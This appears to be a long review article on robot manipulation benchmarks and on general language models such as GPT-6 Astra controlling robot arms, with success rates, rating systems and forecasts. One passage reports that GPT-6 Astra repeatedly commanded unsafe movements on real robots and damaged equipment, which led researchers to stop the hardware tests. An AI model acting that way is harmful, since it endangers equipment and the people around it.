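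LIBERO-PRO changes LIBERO's tasks in ways that a policy that understands them should be able to handle. It alters the color or size of objects, moves them, rewords the instruction, sets a slightly different task or changes the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA and two policies from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. All three succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard test, but when the objects in the Goal suite were in new places, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

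In the most telling experiments, the arm had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed the gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It also made almost the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. A policy that used the camera to find the bottle, or followed the instruction, should have behaved differently in at least one of these cases.

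The policies' apparent tolerance of reworded instructions may therefore be a bad sign, because rewording an instruction has no effect on a policy that ignores it.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven things separately: the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of the objects. The table shows success rates for three of these and for the whole test. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with a different training recipe. ΔWAM is a world action model, a type of policy that learns to predict how the scene will look as well as how the robot should move.

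| Change | OpenVLA, 2025 | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | ΔWAM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| All seven changes | 15.6% | 69.6% | 87.8% |

When the camera viewpoint changed, OpenVLA succeeded 0.8% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 56.4% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT still worked with a new background but mostly failed when its arm started in a different position, as one would expect of a policy that has learned a movement from a fixed starting point.

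With altered instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.0% of the time on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite. This is probably because all tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so the policy needs the instruction to identify the task. In the other suites, the scene alone can indicate the task.

Memorization does not fully explain these results, however. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 74.2% of attempts with a changed layout, and π0.5 kept more than a third of its successes on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, success also depended on how far the object had moved. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed at half the distance that π0.5 could tolerate. These policies seem to adjust a learned movement within some range around the demonstrations, and the range is wider for the better policies.

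The odds of success on LIBERO-Plus grew about threefold in a year from OpenVLA-OFT to ΔWAM, but most of that apparent gain comes from which policies researchers happened to test. The same comparison in *ΔWAM* puts π0.5, which was already public in September 2025, at 85.7%, only 2.1 points below ΔWAM. ΔWAM still scores about ten points lower on LIBERO-Plus than on the standard LIBERO test, and *ΔWAM* reports that the policy has not solved shifts in viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

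### Household chores and the Q-score

*BEHAVIOR* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 100 activities and used people in virtual reality as the reference for human performance. Its successor, BEHAVIOR-1K, defines 1,000 chores that people would like robots to help with. Its simulator models cloth, liquids, heating and slicing, so a robot can fold clothes or cook food as well as carry things.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge used 50 of these activities, among them washing dog toys, spraying for bugs and making a pizza. The default robot is a wheeled humanoid with two arms, which often has to work in several rooms. The organizers supplied 200 teleoperated demonstrations for each task, more than 1,200 hours in total. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) reports that a task takes 6.6 minutes on average and the longest take about 14. A robot had twice the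 average human time to complete a task.

As in LIBERO, logical conditions define the goal, but BEHAVIOR also gives partial credit:

Q = goal conditions satisfied at the end / all goal conditions

One activity is assembling gift baskets. Suppose a simplified version requires a candle and a biscuit in each of four baskets, which makes eight conditions. A robot that has all four candles and one biscuit in place when time runs out scores 5/8, or 0.625. If one of the candles falls out before then, the score is 0.5, because only the final state counts. A biscuit on the rim of a basket earns nothing. Where a goal allows several solutions, the score is based on the one the robot came closest to completing.

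If a robot finishes two attempts out of ten and scores 0.625 on each of the other eight, its Q-score for the task is 0.7 but its success rate is 20%. The challenge ranks teams by their average Q-score over all tasks.

### How the 2025 winners did it

Robot Learning Collective, a small independent team, won the BEHAVIOR Challenge with a Q-score of 0.260 and full success in 12.4% of attempts on the hidden test. Nvidia's entry, described in *Openpi Comet* (2025), came second with 0.251 and 11.4%. Four of the 18 teams on the *Challenge Leaderboard* scored zero.

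Both leading teams started from π0.5 and trained it further on the demonstrations. Larchenko and colleagues spent about $13,000, most of it on a 15-day training run on eight processors, followed by about a week of extra training for each of several groups of tasks.

They replaced the written instructions with a learned code for each task, which was enough because the test contained the same 50 tasks as the training data. They also had to tell the policy how far through a task it was, because a policy that reacts only to the current image can confuse different stages that look alike. In a task with a radio, for example, the camera image is nearly the same when the robot picks the radio up at the start and when it puts it back at the end. Their model therefore predicts the current stage of the task, and it moves on when at least two of its last three predictions are for the next stage.

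A simple rule about the gripper had perhaps the largest effect. When the robot missed an object, it closed its gripper anyway and got stuck, because the demonstrations rarely showed the gripper reopening after a miss. The rule opens the gripper whenever it is closed at a stage where it was never closed in the demonstrations. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where failed grasps were common.

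The examples were missing because the simulator went back to the start of a step whenever an operator failed at it, and the recording omitted the failure. A robot therefore cannot learn from these demonstrations what to do after a mistake.

### Why errors compound

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time therefore completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

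| Success per step | Task of 2 steps | Task of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

Task length explains only part of the gap in success rates between LIBERO and BEHAVIOR. If picking up a bowl and putting it down are two steps, a LIBERO policy with a 98.6% success rate gets each step right about 99.3% of the time. At that rate it would complete about 87% of 20-step tasks, far more than any BEHAVIOR team has achieved, so BEHAVIOR's individual steps must also be harder. Larchenko and colleagues found that clumsiness in picking up or releasing objects caused about a third of failures, more than any other problem. The tasks their robot never completed usually contained one step that needed great precision or a careful sequence of actions. If a robot had a 99% chance of success on each of 19 steps and a 10% chance on one more,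 it would complete the whole task only about 8% of the time.

In practice, steps are not independent. A mistake can leave the robot in a position absent from its training data, which makes the next step less reliable and the result worse than the formula predicts. The ability to recover from mistakes can greatly improve the result. If a robot with 95% reliability per step can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its failure rate per step falls from 5% to 0.25%, and it completes 95% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%.

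Partial credit reduces the effect of compounding errors on the score. If a robot has a 95% chance of success at each step and does not recover from failures, it completes an average of 61% of a 20-step task before its first failure. A robot can therefore have a Q-score of about 0.6 while failing to complete the task in most attempts.

### The 2026 challenge

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge kept the 50 tasks, added 50 new ones, again with 200 demonstrations each, and increased the number of homes from three to seven. Its *Evaluation and Rules* cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time and restricted the robot to its own cameras, depth sensing and body position. Teams could use any method, including language models, but could not assemble a submission from the best of several runs.

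*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists the official results on the hidden test. A team called The North Star won with a Q-score of 0.683 and full success in 48.2% of attempts. The leaderboard describes its method as hierarchical, with recursive self-improvement. He, Ye and colleagues came second with a Q-score of 0.615 and full success in 41.2% of attempts. The sixth-place team's success rate of 28.9% was more than twice that of the 2025 winner.

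The submission deadlines were 11 months apart. The table shows three ways to calculate the progress between them, with the Q-score treated like a success rate.

| Comparison | 2025 | 2026 | Odds multiplied by | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners' success rates, hidden test (50 tasks, then 100) | 12.4% | 48.2% | 6.6 | about 8 |
| Success rates on the 50 older tasks, public test (winner, then runner-up) | 11.2% | 38.1% | 4.9 | about 6 |
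| Q-score of the 2025 winners' own policy, 50 older tasks | 0.260 | 0.371 | 1.7 | about 1.8 |

The first row shows progress about as fast as the recent pace in software, where the odds grow roughly sevenfold a year. It may slightly overstate the robots' progress, because He and colleagues' system did better on the new tasks (43.8%) than on the old ones. But the shorter time limit made the 2026 test harder.

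Compounding also magnifies small improvements. If every task had 20 independent steps, a rise in task success from 12.4% to 48.2% would require the success rate per step to rise from about 90% to 96%. The odds of getting a single step right would grow only threefold. A system that fails most long tasks can therefore show a large gain in its odds of completing them after a fairly modest improvement in each movement.

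The last row comes from *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026). The team kept its 2025 design, based on π0.5, and mainly trained it for longer and on more tasks. The gain was much smaller than the gain between the winning systems, so more training of an existing policy accounts for only a small part of the year's progress.

He and colleagues instead built a world action model from Cosmos 3, the family of Nvidia models that also did well on Physics-IQ. Trained on all 100 tasks, it completed 21.3% of attempts on the public test. Adding small sets of extra weights for 17 groups of tasks raised this to 26.9%. Each group contained only tasks that start in different rooms, to make the policy less likely to mix them up. The researchers then chose the best configuration for each task and added extra weights for picking, placing, opening and closing, which raised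 the rate to 38.1%. A good part of the final score therefore came from fitting the system to particular tasks and movements, which would be harder to do for a robot with an open-ended list of chores.

They used no closed models, so the jump in BEHAVIOR scores does not depend on GPT-6 Astra. Given notes prepared from the demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra completed 37 of the 100 tasks within the official step budget, with one attempt at each. Larchenko and colleagues used it for 14 tasks where their own policy was weak. Its Q-score on those tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their policy.

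Much of the remaining problem is reliability. When He and colleagues counted a test situation as solved if any of their earlier runs had solved it, the success rate rose from about 41% to 79.5%. The robot had therefore managed most of the situations at least once, though 79.5% is not a fair score because it combines many runs and different versions of the system. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a more realistic gain, from 40.6% to 45.4% full success on the public test, from watching for failures and correcting them during the attempt.

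BEHAVIOR still tests only chores for which the robot has demonstrations, even in its hidden test. Objects and the robot start in new places, so replaying a recorded movement would not be enough. But a 48% success rate is weak evidence of how the same robot would do on a chore that nobody had demonstrated.

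## Manipulation on real robots, 2024 to 2026

On real robots, a policy's success rate depends most on whether it has been trained on the task. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, the policy that both leading teams in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge started from, on a Franka arm in autumn 2026. After training on 100 demonstrations of each task, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of attempts. The paper also tested five VLAs and three general language models without such training, and none succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category of task.

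Few real-robot tests have run unchanged long enough to measure a rate of progress. Playground's Robot Intelligence Index is meant to fill this gap by combining results from several benchmarks. The strongest claim that progress sped up in autumn 2026 comes from this index.

### Why the scores are scarce

After every attempt on a real robot, somebody has to put the objects back in place, which a simulator does automatically. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators for this kind of work. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a June 2026 essay by the roboticist Chris Paxton, describes a competition at Meta in which robots had to find and move household objects. About 60 teams entered the simulated round, and the organizers tested three of the entries on a real robot, a $25,000 model.

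Robots also wear out. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes ten robots that outside teams can control over the internet. The cheaper arms break down much more often than the industrial ones, and each breakdown stops the test until someone repairs the arm.

The person who sets up the scene can change the result too. Yakefu and colleagues report that one policy's success rate on one task, with the same props, can swing from 0% to 100% between test sessions. They had three groups test the same policies on two tasks. The policies' developers got the best results, because they tended to put objects where the robot had succeeded before. People who had only read the instructions got inconsistent results, because they didn't know how much the objects' positions were supposed to vary.

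The organizers lay a photograph of the starting scene over the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. This makes scores steadier. The photographs are held back from training but come from the same set of recordings as the training demonstrations, so the test provides little evidence of how robots handle unusual arrangements.

Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna calls evaluation "the bottleneck" because getting a clear signal takes so long once models do fairly well (quoted in Paxton, 2026). Distinguishing a 95% success rate from 97%, so that the difference is twice its standard error, takes about 770 attempts per policy. At three minutes per attempt, including resetting, that is almost 40 hours of robot time for each policy.

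### Thirty tasks on a table

Table30, the first RoboChallenge benchmark, has 30 tasks on or around a fixed table, such as stacking bowls, plugging in network cables and making a vegetarian sandwich. Teams can train on up to 1,000 demonstrations per task. Each policy gets ten attempts at each task, so its overall success rate is based on 300 attempts and has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The benchmark also has a partial-credit score, which loses half a point for every retry.

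Yakefu and colleagues published the first results in October 2025. The middle column of the table shows results for policies trained separately for each task. For the last column, volunteers trained one policy per robot type to do all of that type's tasks, with only about 50 demonstrations per task.

| Policy | Trained per task | One policy for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 28.3% | 9.0% |
| π0.5 | 42.7% | 17.7% |

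π0's successor, π0.5, had roughly double the odds of success in both settings. When trained separately for each task, π0 completed two tasks at least 80% of the time, and π0.5 completed ten. But π0.5 failed every attempt at seven of the 30 tasks, including watering a plant and wiping a table. It earned 60 of 100 progress points for sorting books but never finished the task.

Across all the policies tested, the average success rate was 42% on simple pick-and-place tasks and 8% on tasks with soft materials. It was lowest, at 5%, on tasks where the camera image looks the same at different stages. The BEHAVIOR winners had to work around the same problem.

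By February 2026 a policy called DM0 had reached a 37.3% success rate, according to Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a page that collects benchmark results. The page also lists 17.7% for π0.5 as a single policy for many tasks. If the two results are comparable, the odds of success rose 2.8-fold. Some of that gain may be due to more careful training, since college volunteers prepared the π0.5 entry. RoboChallenge lets teams run their policies on their own computers, and the organizers acknowledge that they cannot check whether a team used one policy throughout.

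### Blind comparisons in many laboratories

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares robot policies across laboratories without requiring identical setups. An evaluator sets up any scene and chooses any task. A server assigns two policies without revealing which they are, and the robot tries the task with each in turn from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why. Lighting and tables can differ between laboratories because only the two attempts in a pair need similar conditions.

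A statistical model then turns the preferences into a ranking. In its basic form, the model gives each policy an ability score, and the difference between two policies' scores determines the odds that one beats the other. Atreya and colleagues added task difficulty to the model, because a task too hard for both policies reveals little about which is better.

The first RoboArena study covered seven policies at seven universities. After each of the 612 paired comparisons, the evaluators also tried the other five policies on the same task. Together, the 4,284 attempts produced a full ranking. The ranking from paired comparisons was closer to this full ranking than the one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good approximation. This check favors RoboArena somewhat, because the full ranking used the same tasks as the comparisons.

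On RoboArena, a team earns evaluations of its own policy by evaluating other teams' policies, but Paxton's essay reports that some teams often left assigned evaluations unfinished. RoboArena now flags policies with few comparisons. Spirit v1.6, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, had just taken first place when it was flagged. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) gives its rating as 1,924, against 1,881 for the runner-up, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy.

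A rating like this does not measure how often a robot succeeds. π0-FAST was the strongest policy in RoboArena's first study, but on NVIDIA's simulated RoboLab benchmark, whose ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's, it succeeded in 6.4% to 23.3% of attempts, depending on the group of tasks.

### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar ones

RoboColosseum uses both kinds of test. In one part, each VLA trains on 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded at the test site with the same robot, and then gets 25 attempts. In the other, evaluators invent tasks in offices, homes, food courts and factories, and two anonymous models try each task without having trained on it. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, the project ran 5,699 of these comparisons at 124 sites.

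Success on the invented tasks fell from 30.7% on those that people rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. Progress through the tasks also fell, from 57% to 3.5%, so the failures were not limited to the last step. MolmoAct2 was the best VLA in every category of these tasks, but π0.5 did much better than MolmoAct2 after both had trained on the same demonstrations. The ability to do new tasks seems fairly separate from the ability to learn quickly from demonstrations.

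Results also depended on the type of robot. On a walking humanoid, the policies completed none of the five tasks even after training, though they made 13% to 23% of the required progress.

*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) trained policies on 1,200 demonstrations with a low-cost arm, then tested them on new pairings of familiar objects and familiar spatial descriptions. Because only the pairing is new, a failure is easier to interpret than on an invented task, which can be new in many ways at once. In training, for example, the arm picked up a striped cup described as upside down and also moved a white cup, but the white cup was never described as upside down. In the test, an upright and an upside-down white cup stood side by side, and the arm had to take the upside-down one.

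| Policy | Familiar pairings | New pairings | New pairings, matched scenes | Same scenes, target named directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 60.8% | 89.2% |
| π0.5 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 45.0% | 83.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 67.5% | 44.3% | 41.7% | 81.7% |

For the last column, the researchers kept the scene and the required movement but replaced a description such as "the crushed soda can closest to the airplane" with "the crushed Coke can". Success rose by 28 to 40 points. The arm could usually make the movement, so poor motor control explains only a small part of the failures. However, training had also included direct instructions like this, which gave them some advantage.

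The three policies did worst at counting. When asked to leave a certain number of objects in the bowl, in pairings that training had not covered, they failed all 150 attempts, and in 148 of them the arm did nothing. They succeeded at least 80% of the time when the bowl already held the right number and the arm only had to stay still. Since the arm also did nothing in almost all the failed attempts, these successes are weak evidence that the policies can count.

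Put together, these studies give very different success rates for π0.5 alone.

| Test of π0.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RoboColosseum, two-armed robot, 100 demonstrations per task | 93.6% |
| RoboColosseum, Franka arm, 100 demonstrations per task | 84% |
| Spa-Bench, familiar pairings | 68.3% |
| Table30, trained per task | 42.7% |
| Spa-Bench, new pairings | 40.7% |
| Table30, one policy for many tasks | 17.7% |
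| RoboColosseum, invented tasks | 13% or less in every category |

A chart that took the best published real-robot score of each year could therefore show almost any trend.

### From ratings to odds

Playground avoids this problem by comparing policies only with others on the same benchmark. It combines the results into ratings, which work like those of chess players:

odds that A outscores B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) / 400)

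A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of about 120 means two to one. On such a scale, Spirit v1.6's 43-point lead on RoboArena would mean odds of only 1.3 to 1. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led the index with 2,051 points, about 800 more than π0, the best policy of October 2024. Its odds of outscoring π0 are therefore roughly 100 to 1.

Playground's figures imply that the leader's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months over two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. The five-month figure covers the whole period, so it includes the recent jump and obscures a slow stretch in the middle. The first row and the doubling times are calculated from those figures.

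| Period | Leader's odds multiplied by | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to August 2025 | nearly 5 | about 4.5 months |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 2.4 | about 9.5 months |
| August to November 2026 | more than 9 | about 4 weeks |

So the year to August 2026 was slow even for robotics. Paxton's June 2026 essay supports this with evidence from other leaderboards, where older policies were holding up well. For example, π0.5 was still second on RoboLab.

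The evidence for the five-week doubling is weaker. About three quarters of the three-month gain came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which together added 281 points within eight days. Before that, four successive leaders had stayed near 20 to 1 against π0, so an exponential curve fitted to these points mostly reflects one large jump. GPT-6.2 Astra had also been out for only six days when Playground published its ratings. Dedicated robot models stayed on the slower trend.

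### What outscoring means

The odds of outscoring another policy can grow much faster than the odds of success. If one policy succeeds 10% of the time and another 20%, their odds of success differ by a factor of 2.25. With ten attempts each, the better policy outscores the other about four times as often as it is outscored. With 300 attempts each, luck matters much less, and the better policy comes out ahead practically every time.

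A comparison with Ember-0, the benchmark with a real two-armed robot, suggests how large the difference is in practice. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by 317 points, which means the odds of outscoring another model rose sixfold, while the odds of success on Ember-0 nearly tripled.

The caution applies most to the 21-fold rise in the leader's odds on precision tasks. *RoboDojo* (2026) explains that on its precision tasks, errors in the robot's path can prevent a part from going in at all. Where most policies score near zero, a policy can outscore nearly all of them with a few successes, so the leader's odds could rise 21-fold even if the robot still usually fails.

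Playground's other measure is easier to interpret. It is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time, on five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025. That share rose eight points in the year to August 2026, from 17% to 25%, and another 18 points by November, to 43%. The threshold exaggerates some gains and hides others, since a task is added to the count when success rises from 79% to 80% but not when it rises from 10% to 70%. Still, the threshold alone is unlikely to explain such a large acceleration, and the measure doesn't depend on the odds of outscoring an opponent.

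Independent evidence from RoboColosseum supports part of the claim, that general models had caught up with VLAs by October. In 901 comparisons between a general model and a VLA, the general model got further in 394 and the VLA in 265. But the trials ended before the two November releases that account for most of the jump. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on a later test, Robots' Last Exam, a new set of ten workplace scenarios that include making milk tea and coffee. These scores show that the models' manipulation ability is limited, but they are poor evidence about the rate of improvement, because earlier models could not have scored lower.

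Playground also has a commercial interest, because it offers to evaluate developers' models, so independent replication would be useful. However, its data show a slow year, which a company trying to promote robotics would be unlikely to invent.

### Robot skill and coding skill

General models often control a robot by writing code, so models that code better should also control robots better. Playground compared the ratings of 21 language models with their results on 13 coding benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.81. But the newest leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, rate 382 and 190 points higher than their coding results predict. A gap of 382 points is a factor of nine in the odds of winning.

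Something other than coding skill improved in the two leaders, and training aimed at robots, which Playground suggests, is a reasonable guess. Playground measures coding skill as an average percentile, and percentiles bunch up near the top, so a small rise there could reflect a large gain in skill. Google's models are evidence against this explanation of the leaders' ratings. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84 but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the rating by 317 points. Gemini 4 Carbon has nearly the same coding percentile as GPT-6.2 Astra, yet its robot rating is close to the trend. Accounting for general intelligence scores as well barely changes the result.

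### The forecasts

On the real robots of RoboDojo-RC, the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model use, most of it spent on failed attempts. If the pace of improvement since September lasts another year, Playground projects that the best model will finish nine in ten, at three minutes and $12 per completed task, assuming the speed and price of a single attempt stay the same. At the two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter.

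Raising the success rate from one in ten to nine in ten multiplies the odds of success by 81. A doubling every five weeks would multiply the index odds by more than 1,300 in a year, so in the forecast, success already grows far more slowly than the ratings. Even so, the forecast extrapolates twelve months ahead from three months of data dominated by two releases. In the slower forecast, the odds of success triple, which is less than half the yearly gain at the recent pace on software tasks.

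## General language models as robot controllers: GPT-6 Astra and its successors

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a higher average success rate than any of 40 trained policies on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 manipulation tasks. The testers had not trained it on the tasks or on the robot. It was far better than the policies at tasks that depend on understanding an instruction, but far worse at tasks that need precise movement. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had doubled its predecessor's success rate on a real two-armed robot. A trained policy was by then back at the top of RoboDojo's simulated leaderboard, with a score of 36.05%.

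### From planning to moving

In SayCan, the language model only planned, and producing the movements turned out to be harder. Google's first VLA, RT-2, produced movements, but slowly. Williams notes that its largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands per second. Developers therefore often paired a slow language model, which chose the next step, with a fast trained policy that carried it out.

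Language models without a trained policy did badly at controlling robots until 2026. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system in which GPT-4 generated whole paths for the gripper but needed separate software to find the objects. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that newer models had become better at reaching and grasping, but when controlling the arm directly they completed the full task in at most 5.5% of attempts. They did better when instructing a trained policy.

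### How GPT-6 Astra controls an arm

In the RoboDojo evaluation, GPT-6 Astra chose one movement at a time. At each turn it received the instruction, images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and 14 numbers giving the position, orientation and opening of the two grippers. It received no depth measurements or object positions, so it had to estimate distances from the images.

The model then named a target, such as a point in the room for the right gripper, or gave up. Software checked that the arm could reach the target and executed the movement. On the next turn, the model received new images and was told how far from the target the gripper had landed, so it could correct itself.

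The model kept all its earlier notes but only the images from the last two turns. An attempt ended after 100 turns or when the step budget ran out. Zhang and colleagues left out ready-made commands such as "pick up", because these would have solved part of the task for the model.

Giving a model ready-made commands may not help it control a robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test when it chose from predefined movements based on text descriptions. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test when it worked from images and controlled the movement itself, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

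### The RoboDojo results

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 attempts at each of the 42 tasks, and it succeeded in 472 of 2,100. RoboDojo weights its five task categories equally, which gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 22.48%. DM0.5, the best trained policy on the public leaderboard on 10 September, scored 19.34%. With the same control software as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% and DeepSeek-Flash, which got only ten attempts per task, scored 1.92%, so the software alone cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's result.

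| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best trained policy in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization (new backgrounds, clutter and lighting) | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% (Xiaomi-Robotics-1) |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% (G0.5) |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% (G0.5) |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% (DM0.5) |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% (MolmoAct2) |

GPT-6 Astra leads overall only because RoboDojo includes open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and GPT-6 Astra 20.4%. A robot that could switch to the best of the trained policies for each category would average 24.3% on the full benchmark, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra.

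The differences on single tasks are much larger.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits to form the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Align blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0% | 90.0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
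| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 58.7% |

GPT-6 Astra can surely follow the rules of tic-tac-toe, so its zero on that task must come mostly from errors in handling the pieces. In one mahjong attempt it picked out the correct tile, but it never completed the task. In one attempt at the tower, it knocked over the standing blocks while reaching for the next one. It also missed a moving object on a conveyor belt, unsurprisingly for a controller that plans each movement from a still image.

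Some of these failures may come from the set-up. GPT-6 Astra could only name points to move to, which makes it hard to keep steady pressure on an object, and it had to judge millimetre distances without a depth sensor. Zhang and colleagues point out that their results cannot separate such causes from a lack of physical understanding.

The set-up favoured GPT-6 Astra in another respect. The model received a description of each task and of how the benchmark awards partial credit, while the 40 policies had only the official instruction. For example, the description for picking up an object states that the robot must lift it at least 10 cm. GPT-5.5 got the same descriptions and still failed almost everywhere, so they cannot account for most of GPT-6 Astra's score, but they could well account for a lead of three points. The policies might not have benefited from the descriptions, since the LIBERO-PRO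 tests showed that some trained policies hardly respond to the wording of an instruction.

The simulated result did not carry over to real robots. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests because GPT-6 Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. In the 33 attempts they kept, across 12 tasks, the model fully succeeded once, at stacking bowls. The best policy they list for the complete real-robot test, OpenWAM-α, succeeded 24.4% of the time. The 33 attempts are a selected sample, so they cannot give a reliable success rate, but the equipment damage is still a serious result.

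### One demonstration and six disturbances

Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra does better on a task when shown how to do it. They used 34 of the tasks, with ten arrangements of each, and added one successful demonstration to the model's input, recorded with the objects in different positions.

| Condition | Success rate | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
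|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 22.9% | – | – |
| Demonstration in images and gripper positions | 17.9% | 31 | 48 |
| Demonstration described in text | 12.9% | 18 | 52 |

The loss with images could be luck. Of the 79 attempts whose outcome changed, 48 went from success to failure and 31 went the other way. The 52 to 18 split with text is very unlikely to be chance. On the 15 tasks that GPT-6 Astra had never solved in these arrangements, it succeeded twice in 150 attempts with image demonstrations and never with text demonstrations.

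Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have copied positions from the demonstration into a scene where they no longer fitted. Another possibility is that a demonstration mainly shows what to do, which GPT-6 Astra could often work out already, and does little to make its movements more accurate. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The finding also applies only to a single example under the standard step budget. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* came close to saturation on several benchmarks by combining examples with a much larger step budget.

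GPT-6 Astra was better at learning from its own mistakes within an attempt. Zhang and colleagues took eight arrangements of a pick-up task that it had solved and altered the controls or the cameras without explaining the change. It still succeeded in all eight with all images upside down, in six with the images mirrored, and in four with the direction of every coordinate axis reversed. It succeeded in three when each movement landed about 10 cm from its target in a random direction, and also in three when it had only one wrist camera.

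In one attempt with reversed axes, the robot was supposed to pick up scissors, but after its fourth movement the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table. The model noted that it had confused forward and back, changed direction and lifted the scissors on its nineteenth turn. A robot that replayed a learned movement could not have done this. But eight attempts per disturbance is very few, and no trained policy took the same test. The description of the controls also listed the reversed limits for each coordinate, which may have given the model a hint about the reversal.

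### Supervising a trained policy

Since GPT-6 Astra and trained policies fail at different tasks, a combination could do better than either. The robotics company Galbot tested this in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). In its combined system, π0.5 proposes the next 50 small steps. GPT-6 Astra inspects them and either lets the robot carry out up to 15 or replaces them with its own correction of at most five steps.

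On ten RoboDojo tasks with five attempts each, GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 together succeeded 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded 26% of the time. π0.5's public results on the same mix of tasks work out to 15.7%. About 86% of the combined system's steps came from π0.5, so a fairly small number of corrections from GPT-6 Astra roughly tripled π0.5's success rate. However, Galbot had mostly picked tasks where π0.5 was weak, which left plenty of room for improvement.

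The result was different on RoboLab, where a single arm mostly picks up objects and puts them down. GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, the combination in 46 and π0.5 alone in 18. Unlike the version of π0.5 used for RoboDojo, the version used for RoboLab had not been trained on the benchmark's tasks, so its proposals were of little use to GPT-6 Astra as supervisor.

A third test, in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa, shows the same pattern within one benchmark. Each row covers 25 attempts per system.

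| RoboCasa tasks | π0.5 alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks in π0.5's training | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Longer tasks in π0.5's training | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Longer tasks outside π0.5's training | 4% | 56% | 36% |
| All | 22.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |

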